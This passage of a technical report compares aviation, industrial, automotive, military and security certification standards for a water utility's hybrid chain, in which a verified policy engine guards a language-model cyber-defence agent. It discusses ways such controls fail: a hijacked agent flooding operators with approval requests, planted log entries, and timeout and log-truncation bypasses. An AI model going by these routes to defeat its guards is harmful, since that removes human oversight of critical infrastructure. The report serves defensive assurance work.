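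With an exception for critical alerts (C), the engine allows the request when G ∧ (¬P ∨ H ∨ C). To show that C can change the answer by itself, the tester must set G and P to true and H to false, because C makes no difference in any other case. MC/DC therefore requires a test of an unapproved isolation of a pump workstation during a critical alert, which the engine allows. The test fails and exposes the mistake if the requirement still calls for approval for every pump workstation, but it passes if somebody has rewritten the requirement to match the exception.

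MC/DC has a reputation for being expensive. In a 1999 survey that Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite, more than 75% of respondents from the aviation software industry found it difficult, and 74% called the cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Hayhurst and Veerhusen also cite a case study by Dupuy and Leveson in which the extra tests caught important errors and cost little more than weaker coverage would have.

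For the utility's rules, the solver-based analysis of Cedar is stronger than MC/DC because it covers every possible request. The DO-333 supplement lets aircraft developers offer formal proofs as evidence alongside tests. A companion document, DO-330, covers the tools, so an assessor would want to know why the solver, which Torlak's theorems assume is correct, should be trusted. Level A also requires the developer to account for anything the compiler adds to the finished program that has no counterpart in the source code, whereas the Cedar proofs concern a model well above the level of compiled code.

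### What a trained model cannot show

Traceability is the first requirement that such a chain fails to meet. A training algorithm sets the numbers inside a model, and nobody can point to the ones that implement a given requirement. The agent's written instructions look easier to trace, but even *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, which tries to extend the method to natural-language documents, uses the looser term "structured governance linkage" for them instead of "traceability".

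Coverage is also inadequate for neural networks because it is too easy to achieve. The code that runs a network is mostly multiplication and addition, with few decisions, so every input runs nearly all of it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can reach 100% coverage. A developer can therefore meet the objective while learning almost nothing about whether the network works.

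DO-178C also has an objective for files that change what a program does without changing its code, such as configuration tables. The developer must verify all the behaviour that results from the file. A Cedar policy is such a file, and a solver makes this verification practical. A model's learned parameters could also be treated as such a file, but *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) rules out this approach because nobody could verify all the behaviour that those parameters produce in a large network.

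Dmitriev and colleagues found another route, which works only at level D. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, and the objectives for such requirements apply only at level C and stricter levels. At level D, the developer still needs high-level requirements in ordinary language, tests against them and careful record-keeping. The researchers conclude that a network can meet all of these level D objectives if its developers train and freeze it before use.

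The argument suits a sign reader better than a language-model agent. Level D still requires software to handle abnormal inputs, which for the agent include any sentence an attacker can get into a log. The software's requirements must also pass a review for accuracy and consistency. "Recognise a sign less than 75 metres away" can pass, but "propose isolation when the logs show real malware" probably can't.

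| Evidence | Policy engine and rules | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear high-level requirements | Yes | Yes for a narrow task, doubtful for the agent |
| Links from requirements to code | Yes | No |
| Tests that cover the low-level requirements | Yes | No |
| Structural coverage | Yes | Yes, but it means little |
| Verification of everything a data file can cause | Yes for the rules, with a solver | No |
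| Control of versions and changes | Yes | Yes, if the vendor doesn't change the model unannounced |

The engine's better results count only if the agent can't interfere with it. DO-178C prevents such interference through partitioning, which isolates software components that share a computer. One component must not be able to write to another's code or data, or use processor time reserved for another. The software that enforces the separation must meet the level of the most critical component on the machine. If the utility ran the agent and the engine on one server without partitioning, the agent could fill the memory during a long investigation and the engine would stop answering. If the enforcement point lets requests through after a timeout, an attacker could then get past every rule by keeping the agent busy. Separate machines would be simpler to defend to an assessor, provided that only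 the structured request passes between them and that the enforcement point denies any request the engine doesn't answer.

### IEC 61508: industrial systems

IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as a circuit that stops a pump when the pressure gets too high. It defines four grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs), each with its own failure rate. The rate is the chance that the safety function fails when needed if it has to act no more than once a year, or the number of dangerous failures per hour if it has to act more often or continuously.

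| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A hazard analysis determines a safety function's safety integrity level (SIL). The more the plant depends on the function to reduce a risk to a tolerable level, the higher the SIL.

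The hourly column would apply to the policy engine, which has to stop the agent far more often than once a year. The earlier bound of one false permit every 25 days is about 1.7 × 10⁻³ per hour. Even SIL 1, the lowest grade, allows at most 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 11 years. On these figures, the chain would qualify for SIL 1 only if fewer than about one in 170 false permits were dangerous.

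IEC 61508 applies these rates to random hardware failures, not to software. Mistakes in software are systematic, so developers follow tables of techniques instead, and the tables get stricter as the SIL rises. For specifying the software's safety requirements, for example, the standard recommends formal methods at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends them at SIL 4. These methods could work well for a policy engine as small and well specified as Cedar. This approach assumes that the techniques produce software that fails as rarely as the hardware, which is hard to check. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure to support even the SIL 1 limit.

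One provision exempts a plant's ordinary control system from the safety requirements if the safety system is separate from it and independent, and if nobody claims that the control system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour. This closely fits the hybrid design. In the utility's chain, the agent would correspond to the ordinary control system and the engine to the safety system. The agent would be exempt from most of the paperwork, but the utility could claim little safety credit for the agent's good behaviour, and would need evidence even for that.

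The current edition, from 2010, contains little about artificial intelligence. One of its tables lists AI as a technique for correcting faults and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. The entry covers only that use of AI, and a developer can still use it but has to justify the choice to the assessor. However, the technique is a flexible response to developing problems, which is close to what the utility wants its agent to do.

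A third edition is nearly finished. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2026) registered the final draft of the software part on 1 June, and voting closed on 13 November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition applies.

The draft should help with the engine more than with the agent. IEC's list of changes to the software part includes new requirements on regression testing and development tools, and clearer ones on formal methods. The list doesn't mention AI or machine learning. It mentions guidance on "data driven systems", but in the 2010 edition that phrase meant software whose behaviour depends on configuration data, which is a better description of a policy engine than of a neural network. For the part on complete systems, IEC lists new requirements on common-cause failures, such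 as those a wrong asset list would cause in the utility's chain.

The drafts leave attacks almost entirely to other standards. They require developers to consider malicious action in the hazard analysis, but they set no further requirements on it and refer the reader to the IEC 62443 security standards. A SIL therefore covers only unintentional failures, and this would still be true if one could be awarded to the whole chain.

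### ISO 26262: cars

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 for road vehicles. Developers grade each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. The grade is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management (QM). The utility could similarly ask how much harm losing the pump controls would do, how often alerts involve pump workstations, and whether staff could run the pumps by hand.

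The standard's most relevant idea is decomposition, which lets a developer split a safety requirement between two elements and develop at least one of them to a lower level.

| Original level | Permitted divisions |
| --- | --- |
| D | D and QM, C and A, or B and B |
| C | C and QM, or B and A |
| B | B and QM, or A and A |
| A | A and QM |

In a "D and QM" split, one element must meet the full requirement and the other needs only ordinary good practice. When the split is between a function and the mechanism that guards it, the standard recommends giving the higher level to the guard, which is usually smaller and simpler. This is the closest any of the standards comes to describing a hybrid decision chain. The policy engine would meet the full level, and the agent's developers would follow their normal quality procedures.

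The division is valid only if each element can satisfy the original requirement by itself, so the engine has to prevent every unapproved pump isolation, even if that is all the agent proposes. The elements must also be independent, so the developer has to analyse whether one cause could defeat both and whether a failure in one could spread to the other.

The utility's chain fails both parts of this test. A wrong entry in the asset list causes errors in both the agent and the engine. While the exception for critical alerts is in force, the agent's mistakes about severity would also cause errors in the engine. The utility could fix the second problem by deleting the exception. It could fix the first by having the engine use network switch ports instead of the agent's asset list, and treat every port in the pump hall as a pump port whatever machine is plugged into it. Somebody would then have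 to maintain the record of ports as carefully as the engine's code, because the record would be part of the element that must meet the full level.

Decomposition also saves less work than it seems to, because the developer must still integrate and test the assembled system at the original level.

Dividing one requirement at a time creates a deeper limit. The engine can satisfy "never isolate a pump workstation without approval" without any help from the agent. But suppose the utility also requires the chain to isolate an infected office machine before malware can spread from it to the pumps. The engine only answers requests, so if the agent misses the malware, the engine does nothing. For this requirement, the agent must meet the full level by itself, which no trained model of its size can do. The utility would need another element that could act without the agent, such as a fixed rule that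 cuts off any office machine that tries to contact a pump controller.

### MIL-STD-882E: military systems

The US military's system safety standard grades software by how much authority it has to act rather than by its failure rate, because nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a particular software function will fail. The grades below follow revision E, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and amended in 2023. Anyone applying them should check that no later revision has replaced it.

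An assessor chooses one of five control categories and combines it with the severity of the worst accident the software could contribute to. "Catastrophic" includes a death or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" includes a permanent partial disability or a loss of at least $1 million. "Marginal" includes an injury that costs a day's work or a loss of at least $100,000. The result is a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 is the most demanding.

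| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Autonomous: controls equipment, and no safeguard can step in in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: controls equipment, but leaves time for an independent safeguard | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant: issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
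| 4. Influential: supplies information for people's safety decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the developer must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires neither analysis nor testing.

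The agent's four actions might come out as follows. The severities are guesses, which the utility's engineers would have to replace with their own.

| Action | Category | Worst severity | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open a ticket | 4, because a person decides what to do | Negligible | 4 |
| Block an outside address | 2, because staff can notice and undo it | Marginal: a supplier's monitoring service stops | 3 |
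| Disable an account | 1, because the pump software may stop as soon as it loses its account | Critical | 1 |
| Isolate a pump workstation, with approval | 3, because the operator completes the command | Critical | 3 |
| The same, without the approval rule | 1 | Critical | 1 |

The approval rule moves pump isolation from index 1 to index 3, which greatly reduces the evidence required. Disabling an account is the most dangerous remaining entry. Requiring approval to disable service accounts could move that entry to index 3 as well.

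Category 3 may be generous, though, because it requires several independent safeguards against each hazard. The utility has a drowsy operator and an engine, which are not fully independent because both rely on the same asset list. A strict assessor might choose category 2, which gives an index of 2.

These grades apply to the agent, and the policy engine needs its own. The engine probably belongs at index 1, because if it wrongly releases an isolation command, nothing else will stop that command from reaching the pumps. Engineers can analyse the engine's code but not the agent's model, so an agent with an index 1 action would never meet the requirement.

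Under MIL-STD-882E, if a program leaves the index 1 work unfinished, its manager must record the software's contribution to the system's risk as high, then either fund the work or ask a senior official to accept the risk formally. A military network could therefore field an agent that no analysis can show to be safe, as long as a named official had accepted the risk in writing. That acceptance is accreditation in the sense used here.

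### Can the deterministic part carry the whole burden?

Vendors of policy engines tend to argue that the agent can stay uncertified if the check is proven and safety rests on the check. This approach has plenty of precedent. ISO 26262 permits the "D and QM" division, and IEC 61508 lets an ordinary control system stay outside the safety requirements. DO-178C recognises safety monitors and assigns each one the level of the worst failure it guards against. The idea also appears in the research literature. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a review in which Silva Neto and colleagues sorted 329 publications on the safety of AI-based systems into five approaches, including the safety envelope, which restricts an AI system to a predefined set of safe outputs. The probability argument for a simple guard around a complex component also supports relying on the check.

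Aviation has stricter rules than the car industry. Its standard for complete systems, ARP4754, allows a developer to lower the level of one element if a second, independent element would also have to fail before an accident, but it limits the reduction. For a catastrophic failure, if one element is at level A, the other can be no lower than C. For a hazardous failure, if one is at B, the other can be no lower than D. The traceability problem that Dmitriev and colleagues describe applies at level C and above. A trained model could therefore work behind a monitor where the worst result is hazardous, but not where it is catastrophic, however good the monitor is.

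According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, neither the US nor the European regulator grants a network a lower level just because it is one component of a larger system. Collins took a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots through the US process. The pilots make the decision, so the function is level D, and the network had to meet level D in full. The European regulator will at first refuse machine learning in any level A or B item.

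The main objection to the vendors' argument is that a guard protects only against hazards that somebody has written into its policy as rules, and security policies are a poor source of hazards. A security team usually starts by asking which accounts and programs may do what, whereas safety engineers start from the accident and work back to everything that could cause it. All four standards expect the safety engineers' analysis before anyone assigns a level, and a vendor who doesn't know the plant can't supply it.

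Suppose the night staff at the utility can see the chlorine readings on only one screen, an ordinary office workstation. The workstation runs no pumps, so the policy lets the agent isolate it without approval. If the agent does so, the staff can no longer see the readings, even though every proof about the engine holds and the port record is accurate, and even if the agent is right that the machine is infected. A review of the agent's permissions would probably miss the workstation because it looks ordinary. An engineer who started from "unsafe water leaves the plant" and asked how the staff would notice would reach it within a few steps, and could then add a rule or a second screen.

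The guard-based strategy is sound for hazards that an engineer has traced to a particular action and that the engine can recognise from reliable data. For any other hazard, the agent is the only protection, and the utility's strongest evidence for it is test results. The utility can reduce this risk by limiting what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that could only open tickets, block addresses for ten minutes and isolate machines from a short, inspected list would need far less evidence under any of the four standards than one that can isolate everything except the pumps.

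## What do the newer standards for machine learning add?

DO-178C requires developers to trace every requirement down to code, which they can't do for a trained model. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from the committee writing an aviation standard for machine learning, attributes this to the low-level design, which a training algorithm produces instead of an engineer.

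The newer documents therefore call for evidence about the data, the conditions in which the model should operate, the training process and the system around the model. Suppose the utility trains a small neural network to flag machines that contact suspicious addresses. An assessor can ask who labelled the training examples, what kinds of traffic the network should handle, whether its developers froze it after training, and what the rest of the system does when the network misses something. The utility could answer all of these questions about its own network, but it would struggle to answer them about a language-model agent that another company trained before the utility became a customer.

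### TR 5469: where the AI sits and how well anyone understands it

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, observes that mature safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. It also covers using non-AI safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, which is close to what the policy engine does.

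The report gives an example classification scheme that grades each use of AI by its effect on safety. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical national edition of the report, contains the same scheme. The right-hand column applies it to the utility.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example at the utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
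| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system that can make decisions automatically with it | The agent must isolate infected office machines before malware reaches the pumps |
| A2 | Works inside such a system but makes no automatic decisions | A classifier warns staff that the policy engine may be faulty |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A language model drafts the Cedar rules |
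| B2 | Helps to develop a function that can't | A language model drafts the screen that shows requests to the operator |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The agent proposes isolations, and the engine holds those that need approval |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because of segregation and control | The agent can only open tickets, from a separate machine |

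The scheme also sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods, which developers can identify. Class III has no known set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. One product can contain several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I while the network itself is Class II or III.

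The utility's small detector could plausibly be Class II. The agent is probably Class III, because nobody can specify the right answer for every log it might read. Adding a policy engine doesn't change the agent's class, which describes only the technology itself, but it can change the usage level. At levels A1 to C, the scheme has no known solution for Class III components. At level D, developers can apply the ideas in existing safety standards to a component of any class.

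Whether the utility can move its agent from level C to level D depends on whether the agent can still affect the safety function. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A hijacked agent could do this by proposing a hundred pump isolations in an hour. The engine would give the hundredth request the same answer as the first, but the duty operator is also part of the safety function, and a hundred requests make it more likely that the operator approves one without reading it. The agent therefore affects the safety function even if it never alters the engine.

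A cap on approval requests would reduce this effect. Removing the agent's power to request pump isolations would eliminate it, though the utility would still have to deal with indirect routes to the same harm, such as disabling the pump software's account. The utility has to prove its Level D claim for every such route.

The scheme also assumes that AI at levels A1 to C learns only during development, and it allows learning in use only at level D. An agent that writes notes after each incident and reads them before the next one arguably learns in use, even though its model stays fixed.

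The report uses "supervisor" for a technical control or person that approves or checks automated decisions. It warns that a human supervisor can make things worse. In its example, a driver who doesn't know about black ice can't see why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over. The utility's operator might likewise release an isolation because the delay looks pointless. One remedy in the report is a simulation that shows the supervisor the outcome of each decision. For WS-14, the approval screen could list the pumps that would lose their controls.

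### The successor, part by part

ISO and IEC are turning this material into a technical specification, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. AI specialists from one committee and safety specialists from another are writing it in a joint group. They first planned a single document but replaced it with three on 6 May 2024.

- ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* will hold the requirements. A catalogue entry from January 2025 shows only a registered project.
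- *Part 2* will hold guidance, and the same catalogue shows it at the same stage.
- *Part 3* will hold worked examples. It has reached the committee draft stage, and the period for votes and comments closed on 11 April 2026.

Parts 1 and 2 have probably advanced since that catalogue entry, because worked examples are of little use without requirements to apply. Part 3, at least, must still pass further stages before publication.

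The scope of Part 1 again covers non-AI safety functions that guard an AI system, so it could become the first international specification with requirements for something like a hybrid decision chain. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for Part 1, developers are meant to use it together with existing functional safety standards, so it won't replace IEC 61508. The series also won't do much about attackers. BSI, the British standards body, describes only "general considerations" on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

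### ED-324: a process for aircraft

EUROCAE, a European body, and SAE International, an American one, are writing the aviation standard together. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983. It covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and air traffic control.

The standard's first issue will cover only models that learn from examples labelled with the right answer (supervised learning) and stop learning before installation. Developers can't use it for a model whose failure would be serious enough to require a level above C. By the earlier comparison with DO-178C, an agent that opens tickets might fall within that limit, but one that isolates pump workstations might not.

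As the August 2025 draft stood, the process ran roughly as follows:

1. Safety engineers assess what could go wrong and assign a level. If the result is above C, the developer has to find another approach.
2. The developer sets system-level requirements for performance, data quality and the development process.
3. The developer draws a boundary around the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them.
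4. Inside the boundary, the developer prepares data, then trains and checks the model. More serious failures bring more objectives.
5. The developer implements the constituent in software or hardware and integrates it with the conventional parts, which stay under the existing standards.

The boundary in step 3 is useful for any hybrid chain. At the utility, it would contain the model, its instructions, and the software that selects which log entries the model receives. That software is easy to forget, but if it drops every entry after the first thousand, an attacker can generate a thousand harmless entries first, and even a very good model will miss the attack that follows.

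SAE International and EUROCAE also take a performance-based view, in which a model is safe if it meets set thresholds with an accepted error rate. This makes sense for a camera that detects runways, because fog doesn't adapt to exploit the camera's errors, but much less sense for an agent whose opponent can produce the same error on every attempt. The committee left information security and human factors out of the first issue of ED-324, so it would not cover prompt injection or operator fatigue.

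The schedule keeps slipping. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but the page for EUROCAE's working group, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on information security has the same target date. The committee had hoped to publish the use cases by mid-2026, but they have moved to June 2027, as has a report on reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train language-model agents, so a second issue that covers it would matter more to the utility than the first.

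### Europe's aviation regulator

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been publishing its own guidance while the industry standard is in progress. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the guidance centers on "learning assurance", meaning evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Engineers often draw a development project as a V, with design down one side and testing up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, and calls the result a W.

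The guidance requires developers to:

- check that the data is complete, accurate, correctly labelled and suited to the intended operating conditions
- document how each version of the model came from its data
- show that moving the model from the training computers to the aircraft has not degraded it
- give a numerical limit on how much worse the model could do on new inputs

The last of these is much harder for large models than for small ones. One simple limit from learning theory shows why. Suppose training could have produced any of N different models, and the developer trained on n independent examples. Then, with 95% confidence:

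```
true error ≤ training error + √( (ln N + 3) / 2n )
```

If the utility's detector has 100 learned numbers of 16 bits each, N is 2¹⁶⁰⁰ and ln N is about 1,109. With 100,000 labelled connections, the true error is at most 7.5 percentage points above the training error. A language model with a billion learned 16-bit numbers has an ln N of about 11 billion. Its developer would need more than 5.5 billion independent labelled alerts to bring the square root below 1, and the limit is meaningless until then. At 200 alerts a day, the utility would take about 76,000 years to collect them.

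There are tighter mathematical limits than this one. A developer can also avoid the problem by measuring errors on fresh test data, where the size of the model doesn't matter. But the 3/n rule then applies, and it covers only ordinary alerts.

EASA also sorts applications by how much the AI does on its own. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 it works with a person, and level 3 is advanced automation. The earlier guidance covered only levels 1 and 2. The utility's agent might be at level 1 when it opens a ticket, level 2 when it asks permission to isolate WS-14, and level 3 when it isolates an office machine by itself.

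Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence extends the guidance to level 3. EASA named reinforcement learning and symbolic AI among the added techniques when it announced a ten-week consultation on the proposal. Symbolic AI works from explicit rules and logic, so it closely resembles the policy engine. The announcement's list of techniques is not meant to be complete, and it does not include language models. The addition of reinforcement learning removes one obstacle for language models, but a developer would still have to meet the objectives on data and generalisation.

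The US Federal Aviation Administration decides cases one at a time. When Collins Aerospace proposed its small network for recommending cruising altitudes, it submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. A utility could ask its supplier for the same three things, but it would probably get useful answers only about the tests.

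### British defence rules

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is in force, unlike the documents discussed so far, which are drafts, reports or guidance. It binds the ministry's staff and affects their suppliers through contracts. It explicitly covers language models, though its example is a human resources application. It notes that developers increasingly combine AI with other methods, such as formal logic, and leaves staff to judge which parts of such a mixture the directive covers.

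JSP 936 acknowledges that traceability is often lost at the low-level requirements. Where a model learns a behaviour, developers must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. They must test the model throughout its intended operating conditions, including at their limits, and demonstrate that it behaves safely outside them. Once the model is in use, staff must monitor its performance and its surroundings.

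The directive gives more weight to attacks than ED-324 does. It requires security analysis to cover poisoned training data and inputs that an adversary designs to produce a wrong output. It also suggests that AI systems may need to defend themselves "with minimal manual interference", but it requires humans to remain accountable for a system's effects and in control of them. An autonomous cyber defender would have to satisfy both, and the directive leaves each project to work out how.

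The strictest rule in JSP 936 is that staff must not adopt the AI if gaps in the evidence present too much risk, but the directive doesn't set a threshold. Its cover note describes the document as an "aiming point" and tells teams that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that a 2026 review of the directive by Cockburn and Farrow found eight areas of practical difficulty, including judging whether evidence is adequate.

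Version 1.1 of JSP 936, from November 2024, appears to be the latest. The policy database AGORA still listed it in April 2026 (*JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*). The UK Ministry of Defence promised a review at least every two years, so one is now due. Its *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record officials discussing an update to the wider policy on responsible AI, and panel members asking for it to address agentic AI and cyber security risks.

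In the meantime, the ministry's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook of templates to support the directive. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, it includes "model cards" for individual models and "system cards" for the risks and environment of a whole deployed system. System cards would suit a hybrid chain because they have room for the asset list and the approval process.

The UK Military Aviation Authority's guidance notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (October 2025) points to problems with low-level requirements and how to verify them. It concludes that nobody can yet prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation", meaning that the regulator can't tell developers how to make up for the missing evidence unless something else in the system limits the damage.

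The notice recommends that early projects use models that stay fixed after training and operate within defined conditions. It also suggests safety monitors, built by traditional methods, that limit what the whole system can do. For systems that adapt in use, it mentions manual overrides and "kill" switches. It states that testing cannot replace a disciplined development process, because nobody can test every foreseeable condition. The authority presents the notice as its current position and promises to keep reviewing it.

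### When another company supplies the agent

All these documents call for evidence that is easiest to produce when one organisation writes the requirements, collects the data and trains a model for a single job. The utility could do that for its detector, but not for the agent, which it would buy.

| Evidence | Detector that the utility trains | Agent that the utility buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | The utility can record where each example came from | The supplier holds the data and may not disclose it |
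| Operating conditions | Stated ranges of traffic, times and addresses | Any text that can appear in a log |
| Training | Follows from the utility's requirements | Finished before the utility wrote its requirements |
| Fixed model | The utility keeps a copy | The supplier may change or withdraw the version |
| Surrounding architecture | The utility controls it | The utility controls it |

The training row is the hardest to fix. JSP 936 wants the training to reflect the intent of the requirement, but the supplier of a general-purpose model does not know about WS-14. Even full access to the training data would not show that the model was trained to protect pumps. The directive still requires the same level of confidence in bought AI as in AI built in-house, along with documented origins for all training and test data. Few suppliers of large language models could document the origins of text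 gathered from the internet.

Some of the requirements do transfer. JSP 936 requires developers to analyse any difference between the system in which they demonstrated a model's performance and the one in which they will use the model. The utility could compare the supplier's tests with its own network and then test whatever is missing, such as alerts from pump controllers. It should use logs that the supplier has never seen, since a model may do well on published tests partly because it was trained on them.

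JSP 936 also allows a comparison with whatever the AI replaces. If operators wrongly isolate one machine per 500 alerts, the utility could argue that an agent with the same rate adds no risk. For ordinary alerts, this argument is fair and easier to support than a claim of a very small failure rate. It is weaker against attackers, because a planted log entry may mislead a supplier's agent at every utility that uses the same version, while operators at different utilities may react to it differently.

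For a bought agent, these documents therefore help most with the architecture. TR 5469 describes what the utility should prove about segregation, ED-324 shows where to draw the boundary around the model, and the Military Aviation Authority recommends a conventional monitor outside it. A utility could follow this advice without waiting for the drafts. It would still need a separate security evaluation, because ED-324 leaves the subject of attackers to another report, TS 22440 covers them only in general terms, and JSP 936 refers readers to the ministry's unpublished security policy.

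## How do security evaluation and authorization to operate apply?

Two established official processes could supply the security judgement that the safety standards leave out. Under the Common Criteria, a licensed laboratory examines a product and a national scheme certifies it. Under the US process for authorization to operate, a senior official decides whether an organisation may run a particular system. A vendor that sells the same policy engine to a hundred utilities would want the Common Criteria certificate. But each utility bears the consequences if its own pumps stop, and only authorization to operate requires someone to accept that risk.

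### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, for evaluating the security of IT products. The vendor decides what the laboratory will examine, called the "target of evaluation", and then writes a "security target", which lists the threats, the product's defences and the assumptions about its surroundings. The laboratory tests the defences but takes the assumptions as given. A vendor may also claim to meet a "protection profile", a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls.

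The standard defines seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Each has an official name and a grade of attacker that the product must resist.

| Level | Official name | Attacker's capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Enhanced-basic |
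| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | High |

A higher level means the laboratory examined the vendor's claims more rigorously, but those claims may be modest. A policy engine could reach EAL7 for keeping an accurate log even if it lets the agent shut off the pumps.

The attacker grades are useful because they make the evaluator state how capable an attacker the product must resist, which published prompt-injection rates usually leave out. Evaluators score each attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs, and the product must withstand every attack they can find up to the stated grade. No failure rate is acceptable, so the claim fails if even one attack within that grade works.

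A language-model agent would do badly under this rule. In the Gray Swan competition, participants beat each of the 13 models at least once, using only text. If a vendor claimed that its agent resists prompt injection, a competent laboratory would probably refute the claim even at the lowest levels.

### Where to draw the boundary

The vendor can avoid that problem by leaving the agent outside the target of evaluation. What the certificate means then depends on the boundary.

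| Boundary | What a certificate could mean | What it would take for granted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy engine alone | This version evaluates its rules correctly, and only authorised staff can change them | Every request reaches the engine, the asset list is right, and the rules express what the managers meant |
| Engine and enforcement point | No request that arrives at the gateway takes effect without an "allow" | The agent has no other route to the switches |
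| Whole chain | In the installation described, the agent cannot cut off a pump workstation without approval | Staff keep the installation as described, and operators read what they approve |

The engine alone is a promising candidate for a high assurance level. EAL7 requires a formal specification and design description, and Cedar's Lean model already supplies much of both. The standard doesn't require a proof of the source code, so the gap between the Lean model and the Rust code, which AWS covers by testing, might not rule the engine out. But most of the ways the chain is likely to fail fall under the assumptions in the right-hand column. A buyer who sees "EAL7" in a brochure and doesn't read the security target could easily miss this.

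For the whole chain, the choice of claim matters more than the level. A laboratory couldn't evaluate the claim that "the agent isolates machines only when they are infected", because nobody can write the specification. A vendor could instead list the agent among the threats and claim that even a fully hijacked agent can't isolate a pump workstation without approval. The laboratory could test this by acting as the hijacked agent and trying every route to the switches. The test would cover complete mediation, which the engine's certificate assumes, but it would give no evidence that the agent defends the network well.

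A certificate for the whole chain would also be hard to reuse because it would describe one utility's switches, accounts and asset list. Laboratories mostly evaluate products that many customers install, and a vendor has little reason to pay for an evaluation that helps only one customer.

Existing protection profiles cover products such as firewalls, network devices, operating systems and smart cards, none of which is a language-model agent or the gateway in front of one. The closest match may be two US profiles from 2013 for enterprise access control and policy management, which describe products that decide on requests and enforce the decisions. Both profiles predate language-model agents, and a vendor would have to check whether the US scheme still accepts these profiles.

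The lack of a suitable profile is an obstacle in the United States, where the national scheme evaluates products only against profiles it has approved. Other countries allow a vendor to write its own security target and choose a level. But under the international recognition agreement, governments accept each other's certificates only up to EAL2 unless the product meets a jointly developed profile. An engine certified at EAL7 in one country might therefore count as EAL2 in another.

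### Authorization to operate, step by step

US federal agencies must have an authorization for every system they run. The water utility is not a federal agency, but a US Air Force base that ran its own water plant and wanted the same agent and policy engine would need one. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains the process the base would have to follow. A federal law requires each agency to run a security programme, and NIST's Risk Management Framework sets out the steps.

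| Step | What happens | At the base's water plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the start | The programme finds an authorizing official with the right authority | The official for civil engineering or the one for security forces may be responsible, or both |
| 0. Prepare | The organisation sets its own procedures, forms and tolerance for risk | The programme finds out what this official expects |
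| 1. Categorize | The programme decides how sensitive the system's information is | Somebody grades the logs and the asset list |
| 2. Select | The programme chooses security controls from NIST's catalogue | The list includes access rules, logging and network separation |
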